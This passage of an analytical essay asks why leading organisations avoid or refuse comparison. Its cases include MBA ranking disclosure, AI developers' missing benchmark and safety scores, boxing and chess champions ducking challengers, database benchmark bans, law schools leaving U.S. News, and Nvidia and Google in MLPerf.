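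The pattern is much stronger among business schools. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) recorded which rankings 240 American MBA programmes displayed on their websites in spring 2012. The table sorts the schools by overall rank in *U.S. News & World Report*.

| Rank | Share displaying any ranking |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% |
| 11–25 | 40% |
| 26–50 | 88% |
| 51–75 | 76% |
| 76–116 | 67% |
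| Unranked | 66% |

Adding a line to a website costs almost nothing, so cost can't explain why the top schools didn't display their rankings. Schools whose names appeared more often in the *New York Times* were also less likely to display a ranking, as countersignaling predicts. But the same pattern would appear if famous schools saw no point in telling applicants what they already knew.

The schools also disclosed selectively. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the Princeton Review's unordered list of good business schools, while about 30% of unranked schools did. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72% described them imprecisely, for instance by writing "top 20" when they were 20th.

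These two studies are weaker evidence about refusing a test than they first seem, because the silent organisations had only chosen not to advertise a measurement that somebody else had already made. Maricopa inspected every restaurant whether or not it wanted a grade, and anyone could look up a business school's rank in a magazine. A developer that leaves a published score out of its announcement is doing something similar, but one that stops outsiders from producing the score is closer to the law schools that later withdrew their cooperation from a ranking.

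*In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can 'Lose by Gaining'* (Ethier, 2026) describes a 2026 study that bears more directly on the question of absence. The study, by Chris Moos, a lecturer at Oxford's business school, covered 64 schools from 2014 to 2018 and 13 evaluations (seven MBA rankings, three accreditations and three rankings of whole universities). Moos measured interest in each school by how many applicants sent it their scores on the GMAT admissions test, then looked for combinations of evaluation results that went with high or low interest.

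Programmes could be missing from up to three MBA rankings and still attract a lot of interest if they did well in others. University College Dublin's business school, for example, was missing from three but did well in two others. Schools that were missing from every MBA ranking and relied only on accreditation or their university's standing attracted less interest. Applicants therefore seem to overlook a school's absence from some rankings when they can judge it by its results in others.

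Moos's sample included lower-status schools, and he argues that they too can be missing from some rankings without much harm. This fits poorly with the avoidance hypothesis, which holds that silence is mainly a privilege of the leader. But the evidence is limited. A school may be missing from a ranking because it didn't qualify, and the combinations associated with high interest may not have caused it.

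### Which account fits AI developers?

Leading developers behave differently from leading business schools when they announce a new model. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a typical release now comes with scores on more than 40 benchmarks. If top developers were mainly countersignaling about capability, they would publish far less.

Some of the leading developers' omissions do look like countersignaling. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on the tests where Indian models do best: MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. But several frontier models score above 90 on MMLU, so it barely separates them, much as lenient grades fail to separate strong candidates from middling ones. Recent reports on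 frontier models favour harder tests. Reporting those results is ordinary signaling with a better signal, and it fits the prediction that the strongest developers will resume signaling when a harder test is available.

Countersignaling also needs a second source of information. Outsiders can learn plenty about a released model in general from customers' experience, public votes on sites such as Arena, and other sources. But they usually have nothing to check a particular score against. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. Outsiders may have little beyond the developer's reputation to judge the safety of an unreleased model, so silence about it is hard to explain as a countersignal. That silence fits better with the earlier example of a trusted leader and a partly naive audience.

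We could tell these accounts apart by how a leader treats outside testers. A countersignaling leader relies on other people's information to show that it is good, so we would expect it not to mind outsiders running the test and publishing the score. We would expect a leader that fears the result to try to stop them.

Developers may also stay silent to avoid spurring on their rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has found solid evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders, for example by prompting them to patch vulnerable software. However, it also suggests to a rival that the developer may have made a technical advance, and the rival may speed up its own research. A developer with a valuable lead loses more if the rival speeds up, so it warns less often.

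In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of advanced developers with such evidence publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival can't see but that reaches somewhat fewer defenders. The share of advanced developers that report the danger, publicly or confidentially, rises to 31%, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. These figures depend on parameters that Ding chose, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its strength in the real industry.

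Ding's developer hides evidence that would make it look further ahead, unlike a developer protecting its status. Developers may also withhold information simply for security. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found large differences in how developers report tests of chemical and biological risk. It suggests that some may leave out example questions because these could reveal security-relevant information.

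### What a missing score tells a reader

Readers can infer less from a missing benchmark score when missing scores are common. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Suppose that developers leave out 90% of the scores that would look bad and 70% of those that would look good. A reader who initially thought good and bad scores equally likely should then put the chance that a missing score is bad at 56%. If developers left out 50% of bad scores and only 5% of good ones, that chance would be 91%. A missing score is the strongest evidence of a bad result when almost every comparable developer has published a score on that benchmark, or when the same developer published one for its previous model.

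Readers can also estimate many missing capability scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors account for over 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks the models have in common. They hid some of the scores, predicted them from the others, and were off by a median of 4.6 points. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores about as accurately. A developer that publishes dozens of capability scores therefore can't hide much by leaving one out.

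The predictions could only be checked against published scores. If developers leave out a score because it is surprisingly low, the prediction will be too high in the cases that matter. Half of the errors were also larger than 4.6 points, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of this kind of selection. It estimated models' capability from benchmarks on which at least one frontier developer had published a score, and again from the remaining benchmarks. If developers favour flattering tests, models should look better on the first set. The difference wasn't much larger than random splits of the benchmarks would produce, so there was no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting or of training to the test. This counts against the hypothesis, at least for capability. But the method would miss a developer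 that skipped a benchmark its rivals had reported, because that benchmark would still be in the first set.

None of this helps readers much in judging safety. They can't infer from a model's mathematics and coding scores whether its safeguards hold, and a missing result might mean a bad result, a security concern, a wish to withhold information from rivals, or a test that nobody ran. Readers can at least ask whether the developer ran the test and whether anyone outside the company has seen the result.

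### Does it matter if the best stay silent?

If the top companies that stay silent really do have good models, nobody loses much when their scores are missing from a saturated benchmark such as MMLU.

Otherwise, when the best stay silent, weaker ones can stay silent without being recognized as weak. If every A restaurant in Maricopa had posted its grade, customers would have known that a restaurant without one had earned a B or worse. But about half of the restaurants that didn't post a grade had earned an A. Ginger Zhe Jin, who co-wrote the study, argues in the American Economic Association's *When less is more* (2018) that such a mixture is too confusing for consumers and defeats the purpose of the grades. Weak job candidates benefit in the same way. When references are wrong a quarter of the time, a quarter of the weak candidates are mistaken for people worth 775, because strong candidates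 stay silent too.

The objection also assumes that the leader is good, which is what the test is supposed to find out. In the earlier example, where the leader's quality lies somewhere between 60 and 100, it stays silent only if its quality is below 73, near the bottom of that range. When customers assume that a silent leader must be good, their mistake allows it to stay silent.

When an evaluation measures dangerous capabilities, a developer may not benefit at all from a strong result. In Ding's model, the advanced developer has genuine evidence, and if it stays silent, defenders leave the vulnerability unpatched. But encouraging more public warnings isn't always safer, because a large enough reward for publishing them causes so much racing that the risk of an accident rises. In the model's illustration, adding a confidential channel reduces that risk more than six times as much as public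 warnings alone.

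## Champions who choose their opponents

The contest models predict that a champion who can pick opponents will sometimes pick weak ones. Sport is a good place to check this because results are public and, in some sports, contestants have arranged their own matches.

### Boxing

In professional boxing, managers and promoters negotiate each fight and no league sets the schedule, so a champion can keep a dangerous contender waiting for years. *10 heavyweight champions who ducked their closest rivals* (Hirsch, 2022) gives examples from the 1880s to the 1990s. Hirsch's accounts of the champions' motives are opinion, and fear of losing is rarely the only possible motive.

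Jack Dempsey held the heavyweight title from 1919 to 1926 and never fought Harry Wills, the consensus leading contender, who was black. Dempsey's promoter, Tex Rickard, justified the refusal by pointing to the conduct of Jack Johnson, an earlier black champion, although Hirsch thinks Rickard also saw that Wills threatened his income. Racism alone may explain the refusal, and it also made refusing less risky. John L. Sullivan had openly refused to fight a black challenger in the 1880s and, according to Hirsch, met little backlash.

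Larry Holmes fits the hypothesis better. In the early 1980s he was chasing Rocky Marciano's record of 49 wins without a defeat, and he chose his opponents carefully. His skills were fading, and people thought Pinklon Thomas was the one heavyweight who might beat him. Thomas repeatedly challenged him, but Holmes showed no interest. Holmes still fell short of the record, because Michael Spinks, a light heavyweight champion moving up in weight, outpointed him in his 49th fight.

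Lennox Lewis beat Riddick Bowe in the 1988 Olympic final, but the two never fought as professionals. Hirsch blames Bowe's manager and reports that Lewis was willing to take less than his market value. If so, money is a poor explanation for the refusal.

Other champions fought dangerous opponents once somebody paid them enough. Tommy Burns avoided Jack Johnson until he was offered $30,000 in 1908, and then lost badly. James Braddock had agreed to fight Max Schmeling, but backed out when Joe Louis's camp offered a bigger purse and a share of Louis's future earnings. Louis knocked Braddock out in 1937. Few people had expected Braddock to stay champion for long, so he resembles the older champion in Akin and colleagues' work, who profits from his reputation by facing a strong opponent.

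Johnson himself refused a rematch with Sam Langford, whom he had already beaten soundly. Hirsch thinks Johnson would have won again and refused out of contempt. A refusal that looks like fear to outsiders can have little to do with fear.

Contenders avoid opponents too. In *An unbeaten record isn't everything*, the former boxer John Scully (2016) recalls that most leading fighters of the 1980s avoided Herol Graham, who was awkward to fight and hit harder than he appeared to. Their managers could earn the same money from an easier fight. Scully considers this fair only until a boxer wins a title. His account fits the contest models, which predict that contestants will avoid a strong rival who brings little extra reward.

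A list of champions who avoided someone can't show how common avoidance is, since it leaves out the champions who took every challenge.

### Chess before 1948

Chess champions rarely had to refuse a challenge outright, because they could set the terms. Until 1948 no governing body controlled the world title, so the champion negotiated with each challenger, who usually had to raise the money.

In 1911 Emanuel Lasker answered a challenge from José Raúl Capablanca with a long list of conditions. Under one of them, a challenger who finished only one game ahead would not win the title. Capablanca called this unfair, Lasker took offence at his wording, and the talks collapsed. They did not play for the title until 1921, when Capablanca won without losing a game.

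As champion, Capablanca drew up rules requiring a purse of at least $10,000. Alexander Alekhine found backers in Argentina and took the title from him in 1927. Alekhine then insisted on the same terms for a rematch, which Capablanca couldn't meet after the crash of 1929. Meanwhile, Alekhine defended the title twice against Efim Bogoljubov, whom most people considered a weaker opponent. He and Capablanca didn't play each other again until a tournament in 1936.

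Champions also had a legitimate reason to demand a minimum purse, since professional players earned little and a title match took months of work. But Alekhine seems to have applied the terms more strictly to Capablanca than to Bogoljubov, which is suspicious. A condition that a champion enforces against only one challenger is better evidence of avoidance than one that is merely hard to meet.

Alekhine also misjudged a risk when he accepted a match with Max Euwe in 1935 and lost the title. Euwe promptly gave him a return match, and Alekhine won the title back in 1937.

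### What larger samples show

Bigger datasets avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, though they mostly concern amateurs with much less to lose.

In *Personal bests as reference points*, Anderson and Green (2018) studied whether online chess players stop while they are ahead, using 133 million games played by 70,000 people on a free chess server between 2000 and 2015. The server displays each player's current rating and best past rating. Among players who had just won a game, they compared those who had narrowly set a new personal best with those who had narrowly missed one. Players who had set a new best were 4.5 percentage points, or about 20%, more likely to quit for at least an hour. The increase was 20% when the previous best had stood for at least 20 games and 9% when it was more recent.

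A player who stops at a personal best protects her current rating, since the record itself stands even if she plays on and loses. Anderson and Green interpret the pause as aversion to falling back, though a player who has reached a goal might just feel finished for the day. Whatever the reason, the pause is brief. Among those who quit, the median gap before the next game was 816 minutes for players just above their old best and 752 for players just below it. Anderson and Green also modelled how a nearby record should affect the choice of opponent, but the data didn't support the prediction. The study is therefore evidence that players pause at a peak, but not that they seek out weaker opponents.

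The average may also hide large differences between people. *Personal bests and gender* (2024), which covers 22 million official games, reports that men and women differ greatly in how well they play and whether they compete when they are around their personal bests.

Programming contests give more direct evidence about status and entry. *Falling from Digital Grace* (Deodhar, Babar and Burtch, 2019) studied Codeforces, a site that colours users' names by their past results. Users who had just moved up a colour were 0.8 percentage points less likely to enter the next contest, and those who had just moved down were 1.3 points more likely to. Both effects are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are tiny in a sample where people skipped about half of the contests.

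In October 2015 Codeforces redrew its colour bands, and nearly 8,000 of its 14,060 active users dropped a level solely because of the change. They responded by submitting nearly 70% more solutions. That figure reflects both how often they entered contests and how hard they worked in them. One of the study's two statistical models showed a clear increase in entry alone, while the other showed a small increase that wasn't statistically significant. Still, losing status seems to make people compete harder, which is consistent with a theory that people with less to protect take more risks.

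*Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) found that more skilled members were more likely to enter another crowdsourcing contest. For each standard deviation increase in sabotage by other members, the most skilled fifth became about 12% more likely to enter the next contest, while the least skilled fifth became 16% less likely. These results count against any claim that strong competitors generally avoid contests. They are still consistent with the decision rule, because skilled contestants are also more likely to win.

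### Skiers who took the harder heat

The best test of opponent choice comes from cross-country skiing. In World Cup sprints, the 30 fastest qualifiers choose in turn which of five quarterfinals to race in, and each can see the earlier choices. The early heats leave more time to recover before the final. *Are Some Athletes More Cognitive Skilled than Others when Choosing their Opponents* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2022) analysed 2,040 of these choices from 34 men's and 34 women's competitions.

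| Quarterfinal | Average qualifying rank of its skiers (1 is fastest) | Average World Cup points they earned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 19.3 |

If the skiers had chosen at random, the average rank would have been 15.5 in every heat. Instead the faster ones gathered in the first two heats, where they had to race one another. The pattern was statistically significant for men whether the researchers measured ability by qualifying rank or by points earned over the season, but for women it was significant only with qualifying rank.

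So strong athletes will accept strong opponents if they get something in return. Karlsson and Lunander estimate that a top skier earned about six points more from an early heat than from the third, even without adjusting for the tougher field, and argue that the best skiers should have chosen early heats more often. Those who didn't may have disliked facing strong opponents or underestimated how much rest matters.

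Their theoretical model also complicates the earlier prediction that leaders avoid contests less when rewards are spread more evenly. In the model, two strong and two weak racers compete in one-on-one semifinals, one early and one late. Suppose a strong racer beats a weak one 80% of the time. If only the winner scores, the second strong racer joins the first in the early semifinal when reaching the final through the late one would reduce her chance of winning it by more than about 9%. If the runner-up scores half as much as the winner, that threshold rises to almost two-thirds. A good second prize therefore gives a contestant a reason to avoid her closest rival until the final.

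### Playing worse is not the same as staying away

Several large studies show that people do badly when their position is under threat. These studies measure what happens after a contest has begun, so they are not evidence that people avoid contests.

*The impact of dynamic status changes within competitive rank-ordered hierarchies* (Kakkar, Sivanathan and Pettit, 2019) used 5.2 million observations from the same chess server, counting each game once for each player. People did worse against opponents whose ratings had recently been rising, even after the analysis controlled for the gap between the two players' ratings. Their predicted chance of winning fell from 65% against the least improved opponents to 30% against the most improved. In first-round professional tennis matches from 1990 to 2016, it fell from 52% to 38%.

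Kakkar and colleagues attribute this to a sense of threat. The tennis players served more double faults against rising opponents, but these accounted for only about a tenth of the effect on games won. Rising players may simply be better than their ratings. The researchers argue against this explanation, partly because the opponents with the biggest jumps didn't have the biggest effect, but lagging ratings could still explain some of the result. Whatever the cause, the tennis players couldn't have avoided these opponents, because the first-round draw is largely random.

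Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, found that rivalry on Topcoder, another programming site, lowered the scores of contestants at risk of dropping a status level and raised the scores of those whose status was safe. Topcoder assigns contestants at random to rooms of 15 to 20, so some happen to face people they have often competed with closely. When there was no unusual rivalry in the room, being at risk slightly raised a contestant's score. But each standard deviation of extra rivalry lowered at-risk contestants' scores by about 4.6 points, compared with an average of about 215. Brox and Goller report a related effect in darts, where favourites throw worse when a strong opponent is waiting for the winner.

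These results could give a leader a reason to stay out. If it expects to perform badly against a fast-rising rival when its position is at stake, its chance of winning is lower than its ability suggests. But none of these studies observed anyone staying out for that reason, and on Codeforces the people who had lost status tried harder.

### Taking the choice away

Sports bodies have mostly dealt with avoidance through rules about who must face whom, and when. In boxing, the sanctioning bodies that award world titles rank the contenders and name one of them the mandatory challenger, whom the champion must fight within a set period. If the two camps can't agree on money, promoters bid for the right to stage the fight, and a champion who still refuses can lose the title.

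Chess got rules for choosing the champion's challenger when there was no champion to object. Alekhine died in 1946 while still holding the title, and the international federation, FIDE, organised a five-player tournament in 1948 to fill the vacancy. After that, qualifying tournaments produced a challenger every three years, and the champion had to play whoever came through. For a while, a champion who lost the title was still guaranteed a return match. Mikhail Botvinnik lost the title in 1957 and again in 1960, and both times won it back in a return match a year later. FIDE then abolished the right to one.

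The men's tennis tour requires its leading players to enter most of its biggest regular tournaments, with exemptions for injury and long service. A player who skips one without an exemption gets a zero that counts toward their ranking and may lose bonus money. The draw decides whom the players meet, though it keeps the top seeds apart until the later rounds. Tennis players therefore can't choose their opponents, whereas a boxing champion under a mandatory order may still pick easy ones between the required fights.

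### Giving up the belt

Boxing's rule is weak because there are several world titles. In 1978 one of the sanctioning bodies, the WBC, let Muhammad Ali defend his title against Leon Spinks on condition that the winner face Ken Norton next. Spinks won, then chose a rematch with Ali. According to Hirsch, the rematch paid far more, and people generally thought Spinks couldn't beat Norton. The WBC stripped Spinks of its title and named Norton champion, though Norton had never won a title fight. But Spinks still held the title of a rival body, the WBA, so his rematch with Ali was still for a world championship.

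Bowe did much the same in December 1992, when he dropped the WBC belt into a rubbish bin in front of reporters instead of defending it against Lewis, the mandatory challenger. He kept two other belts and defended against two much easier opponents. Champions still do this. In September 2026, *Boxing News* reported that Hamzah Sheeraz had given up a world title instead of facing Janibek Alimkhanuly, although a boxer may vacate a title for many reasons.

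The sanctioning bodies also have an incentive to be lenient, because they take a fee from the purse in title fights and a star brings in more than a little-known challenger. Scully complains that the bodies let champions skip fights their own rules require, and that promoters and television networks almost always win these arguments.

In 1993 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and his challenger, Nigel Short, arranged their title match outside FIDE, the game's governing body, which stripped Kasparov of his title and crowned another champion. The title stayed split until 2006. Kasparov was free to choose his opponent, and in 2000 he played Vladimir Kramnik, even though Alexei Shirov had beaten Kramnik in a match meant to decide the challenger. Sponsors had failed to fund a match with Shirov, so Kasparov wasn't simply picking the easier opponent, and he lost to Kramnik.

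A champion may not even need a rival title. Magnus Carlsen declined to defend his world chess title in 2023, saying he lacked motivation, and remained the top-rated player in the world. His prospective opponent was Ian Nepomniachtchi, whom he had beaten easily in 2021, so fear of losing is an unlikely motive. Giving up the title did little harm to his standing because everyone could still see his rating.

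### How far athletes can stand for companies

The psychological findings carry over least well to companies. An executive may feel threatened by a rising rival, but the company's model won't perform worse because of it. Sivanathan, who co-wrote the study of rising opponents, has suggested that market leaders can falter in the same way when a competitor suddenly rises. The study's closest support for this is an experiment in which 123 people imagined managing a watch brand. They felt more threatened by a competitor that had climbed from 19th to 7th than by one that had stayed 6th. The experiment measured feelings in an imagined job, and nobody had to decide whether to compete. Grad and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to teams.

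A defeat also does more lasting harm to a boxer. He fights a few times a year, for a limited number of years, and can never regain an unbeaten record. A developer can release a better model within months, which should make one bad comparison less damaging. But a developer can also run a public benchmark privately before deciding whether to publish the results or take part. A boxer can judge his chances only from sparring, so a company may be better at avoiding the contests it would lose.

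How much a defeat hurts also depends on the audience. Scully recalls that leading boxers used to lose to good opponents and soon be back on television, but broadcasters and promoters later rewarded unbeaten records even when a fighter had beaten nobody of note. Buyers of AI models would encourage the same caution in developers if they treated every second place as a serious loss of standing.

The institutional lesson from sport applies better to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on how a contestant feels. A champion loses little by ignoring an order to face a mandatory challenger if another body will recognise him or if the public already knows how good he is. A leading AI developer may have even less to lose by refusing evaluation, since it usually holds no title that a tester could take away.

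## Market leaders that refuse comparison, and one that seeks it

Database companies have refused comparison by using licence terms to stop people publishing test results, and elite law schools have done so by no longer sending data to a magazine that ranks them. The leading AI chip company, by contrast, enters nearly every test, while its rivals often stay away.

### Databases: a ban on publishing results

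In 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, tested several relational databases with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. Their published results showed that Oracle's database was very slow. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt recalls that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department at Wisconsin and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university kept him.

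Oracle then added a licence term that banned publishing benchmarks of its database. Other vendors copied it, and the industry calls it the DeWitt clause. *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, by Olsson and Xin of the database company Databricks, blames the clause for the many research papers that compare anonymous products under names like "DBMS-X".

The basic clause lets customers test a product but lets the vendor control which results the public sees. Some terms also restrict the testing itself. Small Datum's *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021), a database engineer's survey of such terms, found that Oracle's cloud service required approval even to run a benchmark. Google, which had added its ban only in October 2020, didn't let competitors benchmark its cloud even privately.

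The ban seems to have started with a company that had done badly rather than one defending a lead. Relational databases were only getting started in 1982, so Oracle had no established market position to protect. IBM, the largest computer company at the time, still had no such clause 20 years later. Once most vendors had one, though, it probably did a vendor very little harm, because customers couldn't infer much from something so common.

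The usual argument for the clause is that benchmarking is hard, so outsiders will get it wrong and mislead customers. The engineer behind Small Datum agrees that they often will, but replies that vendors haven't always pursued the truth in their own benchmarks either. A dispute in November 2021 gave both sides some support.

### Databricks against Snowflake

Databricks was a newcomer to data warehousing, the business Snowflake was known for. It announced a record on TPC-DS, an industry test that runs 99 queries against a large database. An industry council audits the results companies submit. But Databricks also published figures for Snowflake on the same test, and nobody had audited those.

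Snowflake's founders answered within days in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). They reported that their product finished the queries in 3,760 seconds, less than half the time Databricks had given for it, and that this cost $267, not the $1,791 Databricks had given. Databricks' own run took 3,527 seconds and cost $275.

So two expert companies differed almost sevenfold on the price of running one product on one test. Some of the gap may come from Snowflake pricing its cheapest edition, which it argued was all the test needed. Snowflake's figures weren't audited either, and it used the better of two runs. But it published a script that anyone could run in about an hour for a few hundred dollars, so a customer who doubted both companies could check the price. That would have been much harder if the two had banned each other's benchmarks.

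Snowflake also explained why it would publish no synthetic industry benchmarks. Its founders had fought in the database industry's benchmark wars 20 years earlier, when companies overtook each other every few months. Engineers added special settings that improved a score by a fraction of a percent but made the products more complicated. Most of these settings did nothing for customers' everyday work or even slowed it down.

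This is a good argument against tuning a product to a benchmark, but it doesn't justify stopping others from testing it. Snowflake seems to have accepted this, since it changed its acceptable-use policy to allow benchmarks that are fair, transparent and replicable. The founders also said that Databricks' figures didn't match their internal benchmarks. So Snowflake knew roughly how it would score, and had chosen not to tell anyone until a rival published a worse number.

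Databricks dropped its own ban in the same week and replaced it with a "DeWitt Embrace Clause". If a company forbids benchmarks of its product but tests Databricks, or pays someone else to, the clause lets Databricks test that product in return and name it in the results, despite the company's ban. Amazon's cloud service already had a similar term.

The Databricks clause stops a company from testing Databricks while banning tests of its own product. But a market leader can keep its ban by never benchmarking Databricks, so the clause can't force a comparison. Microsoft's terms were tougher. A company that sold a competing service had to waive its own restrictions on testing simply by using Microsoft's service. Small Datum describes that term as more aggressive than the bans themselves, but it is harder for a leader to avoid because many software companies rely on a large rival's cloud.

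### Law schools: the leader walks out

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools since 1990, and Yale came first every year until November 2022, when its dean announced that it would stop supplying data. Harvard, Columbia, Georgetown, New York University (NYU), Stanford and Berkeley soon followed, and other schools joined them later. Most lower-ranked schools stayed, as did the University of Chicago, one of the few top schools to do so.

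Gerken (2022), the dean, set out her objections in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*:

- Yale pays for fellowships that place graduates in public-interest jobs, but the ranking appeared to count these graduates as more or less unemployed. It did the same to graduates who went on to a PhD or master's degree.
- The measure of student debt ignored programmes that forgive the loans of graduates in low-paid public service.
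- Students' test scores and grades made up 20% of the ranking, which pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers instead of on poorer applicants.
- Measuring debt alone rewarded schools for admitting students who could afford the fees.

She also promised that Yale would publish its own data for applicants every year. Yale would decide what the data included and how to present it, but it wasn't trying to withhold all information.

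The rival explanation is that Yale expected to lose first place and withdrew from the ranking before that happened. A school that is always first can't rise, and even a small fall may hurt it. The columnist David Lat says in Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026) that dropping a single place can affect a school's brand. Leaving early would also have made a later fall less embarrassing, since Yale had already called the ranking flawed.

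Gerken's statement can support either account. She wrote that some of Yale's initiatives "perversely work to lower our scores", which is both a principled complaint and a reason to worry about the next result. Her objection to test scores went against Yale's interest, because its students have some of the highest in the country. But she did not complain about the reputation survey, in which Yale does very well.

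Stanford's departure is harder to explain by fear. It had never ranked above Yale, so it stood to gain if Yale slipped, but it left too. It may have shared Yale's objections. Refusing may also have become less risky once the most admired school had done so, because applicants would no longer take a refusal as a sign of weakness.

Law schools that withdrew from the *U.S. News* rankings could still be ranked, because the American Bar Association requires them to publish their admission rates, students' grades and test scores, scholarships and other data. Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal* describes a letter that *U.S. News* sent to deans in January 2023, after talks with more than 100 law schools. The magazine said it would use public data to keep ranking schools that didn't fill in its survey. It would also give reputation less weight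 and outcomes more. It promised only further work on loan forgiveness and need-based aid, which were central to Yale's complaint.

Yale then shared first place with Stanford for three years and dropped to second, tied with Chicago, in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026) attributes the change to employment and bar passage, which now make up 58% of the formula. The walkout led the magazine to change its formula and give less weight to reputation, one of Yale's strengths, so Yale might have stayed first if nobody had left. Its fall is therefore weak evidence that it was already slipping in 2022.

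The 2026 results for the first seven schools to leave come from TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026), which lists each school's reputation among other law schools beside its overall rank.

| School | Rank by reputation | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1 | 1 |
| Yale | 2 | 2 |
| Harvard | 2 | 6 |
| NYU | 5 | 7 |
| Columbia | 5 | 9 |
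| Berkeley | 5 | 16 |
| Georgetown | 11 | 18 |

None of the seven ranks higher overall than it does on reputation, and Berkeley ranks 11 places lower overall. Chicago, which stayed, is fourth on reputation and second overall. The decision rule predicts this sort of pattern, because a contestant whose standing is higher than its likely result has a reason to stay out. But schools picked for their high reputation will tend to rank lower on almost any other measure, whatever their motives. The ranks also date from more than three years after the walkout and use a different formula, so they don't show what the deans expected in 2022.

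### AI chips: the leader turns up

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. The main public comparison of these chips is MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy and how fast a system runs a trained model. Entrants review one another's results.

In the April 2026 round of MLPerf inference tests, only Nvidia's platform had results for every model. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that AMD, a rival chipmaker, skipped the test on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and said it intended to enter later. Google didn't enter Ironwood, the latest generation of its TPU AI chip. It had entered an older TPU in April 2025 and none in September 2025, although it helped found MLCommons, which runs MLPerf.

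*Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports record participation, with 24 organisations. But NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* counts 14 partners that entered using Nvidia's hardware, so more than half of the entrants were demonstrating the market leader's chips. By Nvidia's count, it has won 291 MLPerf tests since 2018, nine times as many as everyone else combined.

Nvidia also makes use of its rivals' absence from benchmarks. In the podcast interview *Jensen Huang*, its chief executive told Dwarkesh Patel that no rival could demonstrate a better ratio of performance to total cost. Huang pointed to an open benchmark called InferenceMAX and complained, "TPU won't come, Trainium won't come." (Trainium is Amazon's AI chip.) He wanted listeners to infer that the absent chips were worse.

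For Google's chip, Ironwood, that conclusion was at least partly wrong. InferenceMAX, since renamed InferenceX, belongs to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip market. In September, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported the first outside inference results for Ironwood. On one open model, the chip delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than two of Nvidia's chips.

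Two months later, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) reported in *The Iron(wood) Throne* results for four models on longer tasks that imitate the work of AI agents. On one of them, Google's chip beat Nvidia's GB300 system at the same numerical precision and at every response speed, though Nvidia already had a newer, faster generation. On another, Nvidia won by using lower precision, which reduced accuracy somewhat. SemiAnalysis writes very enthusiastically about Google's chip and worked closely with Google's engineers, so Nvidia might well pick different tests, but the chip was clearly competitive.

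Google might have stayed away for less suspicious reasons. It had built its chips mainly for its own use, and Ironwood is the first generation with which it competes to run other companies' models on chips those companies can buy outright. The software that outsiders need was still in private beta in September. Until Google had something to sell, a good score would have won it few customers, and customers' requests were one reason it sought the agent results. Entering MLPerf can also be expensive. The Register's *Congrats, Nvidia and Google* reports that the fastest systems in a 2019 training round, which had only five published entrants, needed hundreds or thousands of chips.

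Google returned to MLPerf in November 2026 with ten training results on Ironwood and Nvidia chips (Google, 2026). Nvidia won every test in that round, according to the company's own account, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Nvidia may welcome these tests partly because they measure speed and leave out performance per dollar, where Google had done best.

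Companies that enter MLPerf can still avoid a comparison on equal terms. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that in April the chipmakers used different system sizes, models and scenarios, and each presented its numbers to its own advantage. In the next inference round AMD did enter the DeepSeek-R1 test and came first, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). AMD used 512 chips, while Nvidia's large entries used 288, so AMD could beat them even if each of its chips were only a little over half as fast as Nvidia's.

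MLPerf also lets entrants retract a result after seeing how they did, because some mistakes can't be fixed after submission. When The Register asked whether the 2019 round had received more entries than it published, an MLPerf official said it was "entirely possible."

### Which predictions survive

The simplest version of the hypothesis, that higher status makes an organisation refuse comparison, fits the cases poorly. If it were right, IBM would have banned benchmarks before Oracle did, and Nvidia would be the chipmaker missing from MLPerf. Only the law schools behaved as it predicts, and even among them Chicago did not withdraw.

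Contest theory fits Nvidia's record better, because it allows for a leader entering when it expects to win. But the theory also predicts that a leader will avoid a close race, and Nvidia entered one in 2019. Across the five training tests in that round, Google was fastest on three and Nvidia on two, and some of the margins were a few seconds.

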